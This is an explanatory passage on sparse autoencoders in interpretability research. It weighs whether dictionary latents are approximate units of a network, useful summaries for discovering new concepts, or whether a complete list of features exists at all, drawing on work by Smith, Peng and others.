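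### The case for latents as approximate units

Someone who thinks a network has definite features can accept that today's dictionaries capture them badly. On this view, a latent is real if it is close to one of those features, and there is fairly good evidence that some are. Latents respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers than in earlier ones when the network is trained, but not when it is random. In GPT-2, far more latents recur between runs when the network has been trained. Removing a semantic latent also changes the model's output much as expected from its weights.

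This view can also explain much of the negative evidence. The restricted dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues could still learn, and the fully trained ones beat them in most comparisons. Probes are trained on labelled examples of one concept, whereas an autoencoder has to describe everything in a layer without labels. Results may differ between seeds only because each run finds different rare features, which the recovery principle of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg does not cover.

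The weakness is that one can make such excuses for any failure. The dictionary may have been too narrow, its L0 may have been wrong, or the benchmark may have been poor. A better test would fix the conditions in advance. Korznikov's group recommends training the restricted versions alongside every new autoencoder and reporting the gap between the two on each measure. If dictionaries are getting closer to the network's units, the gaps should grow as the methods improve.

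### The case for useful summaries

A dictionary could be useful even if the network has no definite units. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and co-workers argued that the distinction in the title explains the mixed record of dictionaries. The disappointing results in steering and probing involve concepts that researchers could already name. Researchers can write a prompt or collect examples for those concepts, so a dictionary adds little. It is more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for.

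Suppose a newspaper wants to know which headlines attract readers. A researcher could train an autoencoder on vectors that summarise the headlines, find the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description is then a hypothesis to test on new headlines. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from that test, so it doesn't matter whether training with another random seed would have produced the same latent.

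This also answers most of the objection from random baselines, since a random direction may lead researchers to a true hypothesis too. The important measure is how many of the resulting hypotheses are both true and new. An experiment could compare a trained dictionary with a frozen one by giving researchers latents from each, without telling them which is which, and counting the hypotheses that tests support.

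Heap and colleagues' results with random transformers are a more serious problem for research on the network itself. The latents accurately summarised patterns in text that the network had not learned. That would be fine for research on headlines, but someone who wants to know what a language model has learned would have to follow up each discovery by intervening on the model or comparing it with an untrained one. A summary can also leave things out, so it may reveal an unexpected motive in a model but cannot support the claim that the model has no others.

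Peng, Kleinberg and Garg helped make this argument before they proposed their theory of atomic features in 2026. The two positions are compatible, since a dictionary can be useful for discovery whether or not its latents are atoms.

### The case against a fixed list of features

Lewis Smith, first author of the DeepMind team's report, had raised a more basic doubt in a 2024 essay, *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. He accepts that networks represent some properties as directions, but he doubts that one can break down everything a network does into such features, so that a complete list of them and their connections would explain it.

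The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example of how this could fail. A chess programmer once said of a rival's program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The description may be useful and accurate, but nothing in the code need correspond to it, because the tendency can result from many rules, none of which encodes it. A language model's caution or dishonesty might arise in the same way, and then even a perfect dictionary could have no latent for either.

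Some earlier findings fit Smith's doubt. For example, latents in an idealised autoencoder split endlessly, and the representation in the counting task is curved.

Successful steering and probing do not refute Smith's view, because they show only that some properties have directions. The DeepMind result fits his view rather well, since a linear probe could detect harmful intent, but a dictionary meant to describe the whole activation vector had no latent that did so equally well. He could also reply to Liu and Deng that tokens are a favourable case. A language model's input and output are lists of separate tokens, so we should expect discrete latents near both ends of the network, whatever happens in the middle.

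Smith says what a network's features are not, but this does not tell researchers what to look for instead. His doubt can still be tested. If he is right, part of the reconstruction error should remain however wide the dictionary is, and explanations built from latents should keep failing on new interventions even when they worked on the old ones. The evidence on the first prediction is mixed. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that extra width left the nonlinear error about the same in the middle layers but may have reduced it in others.
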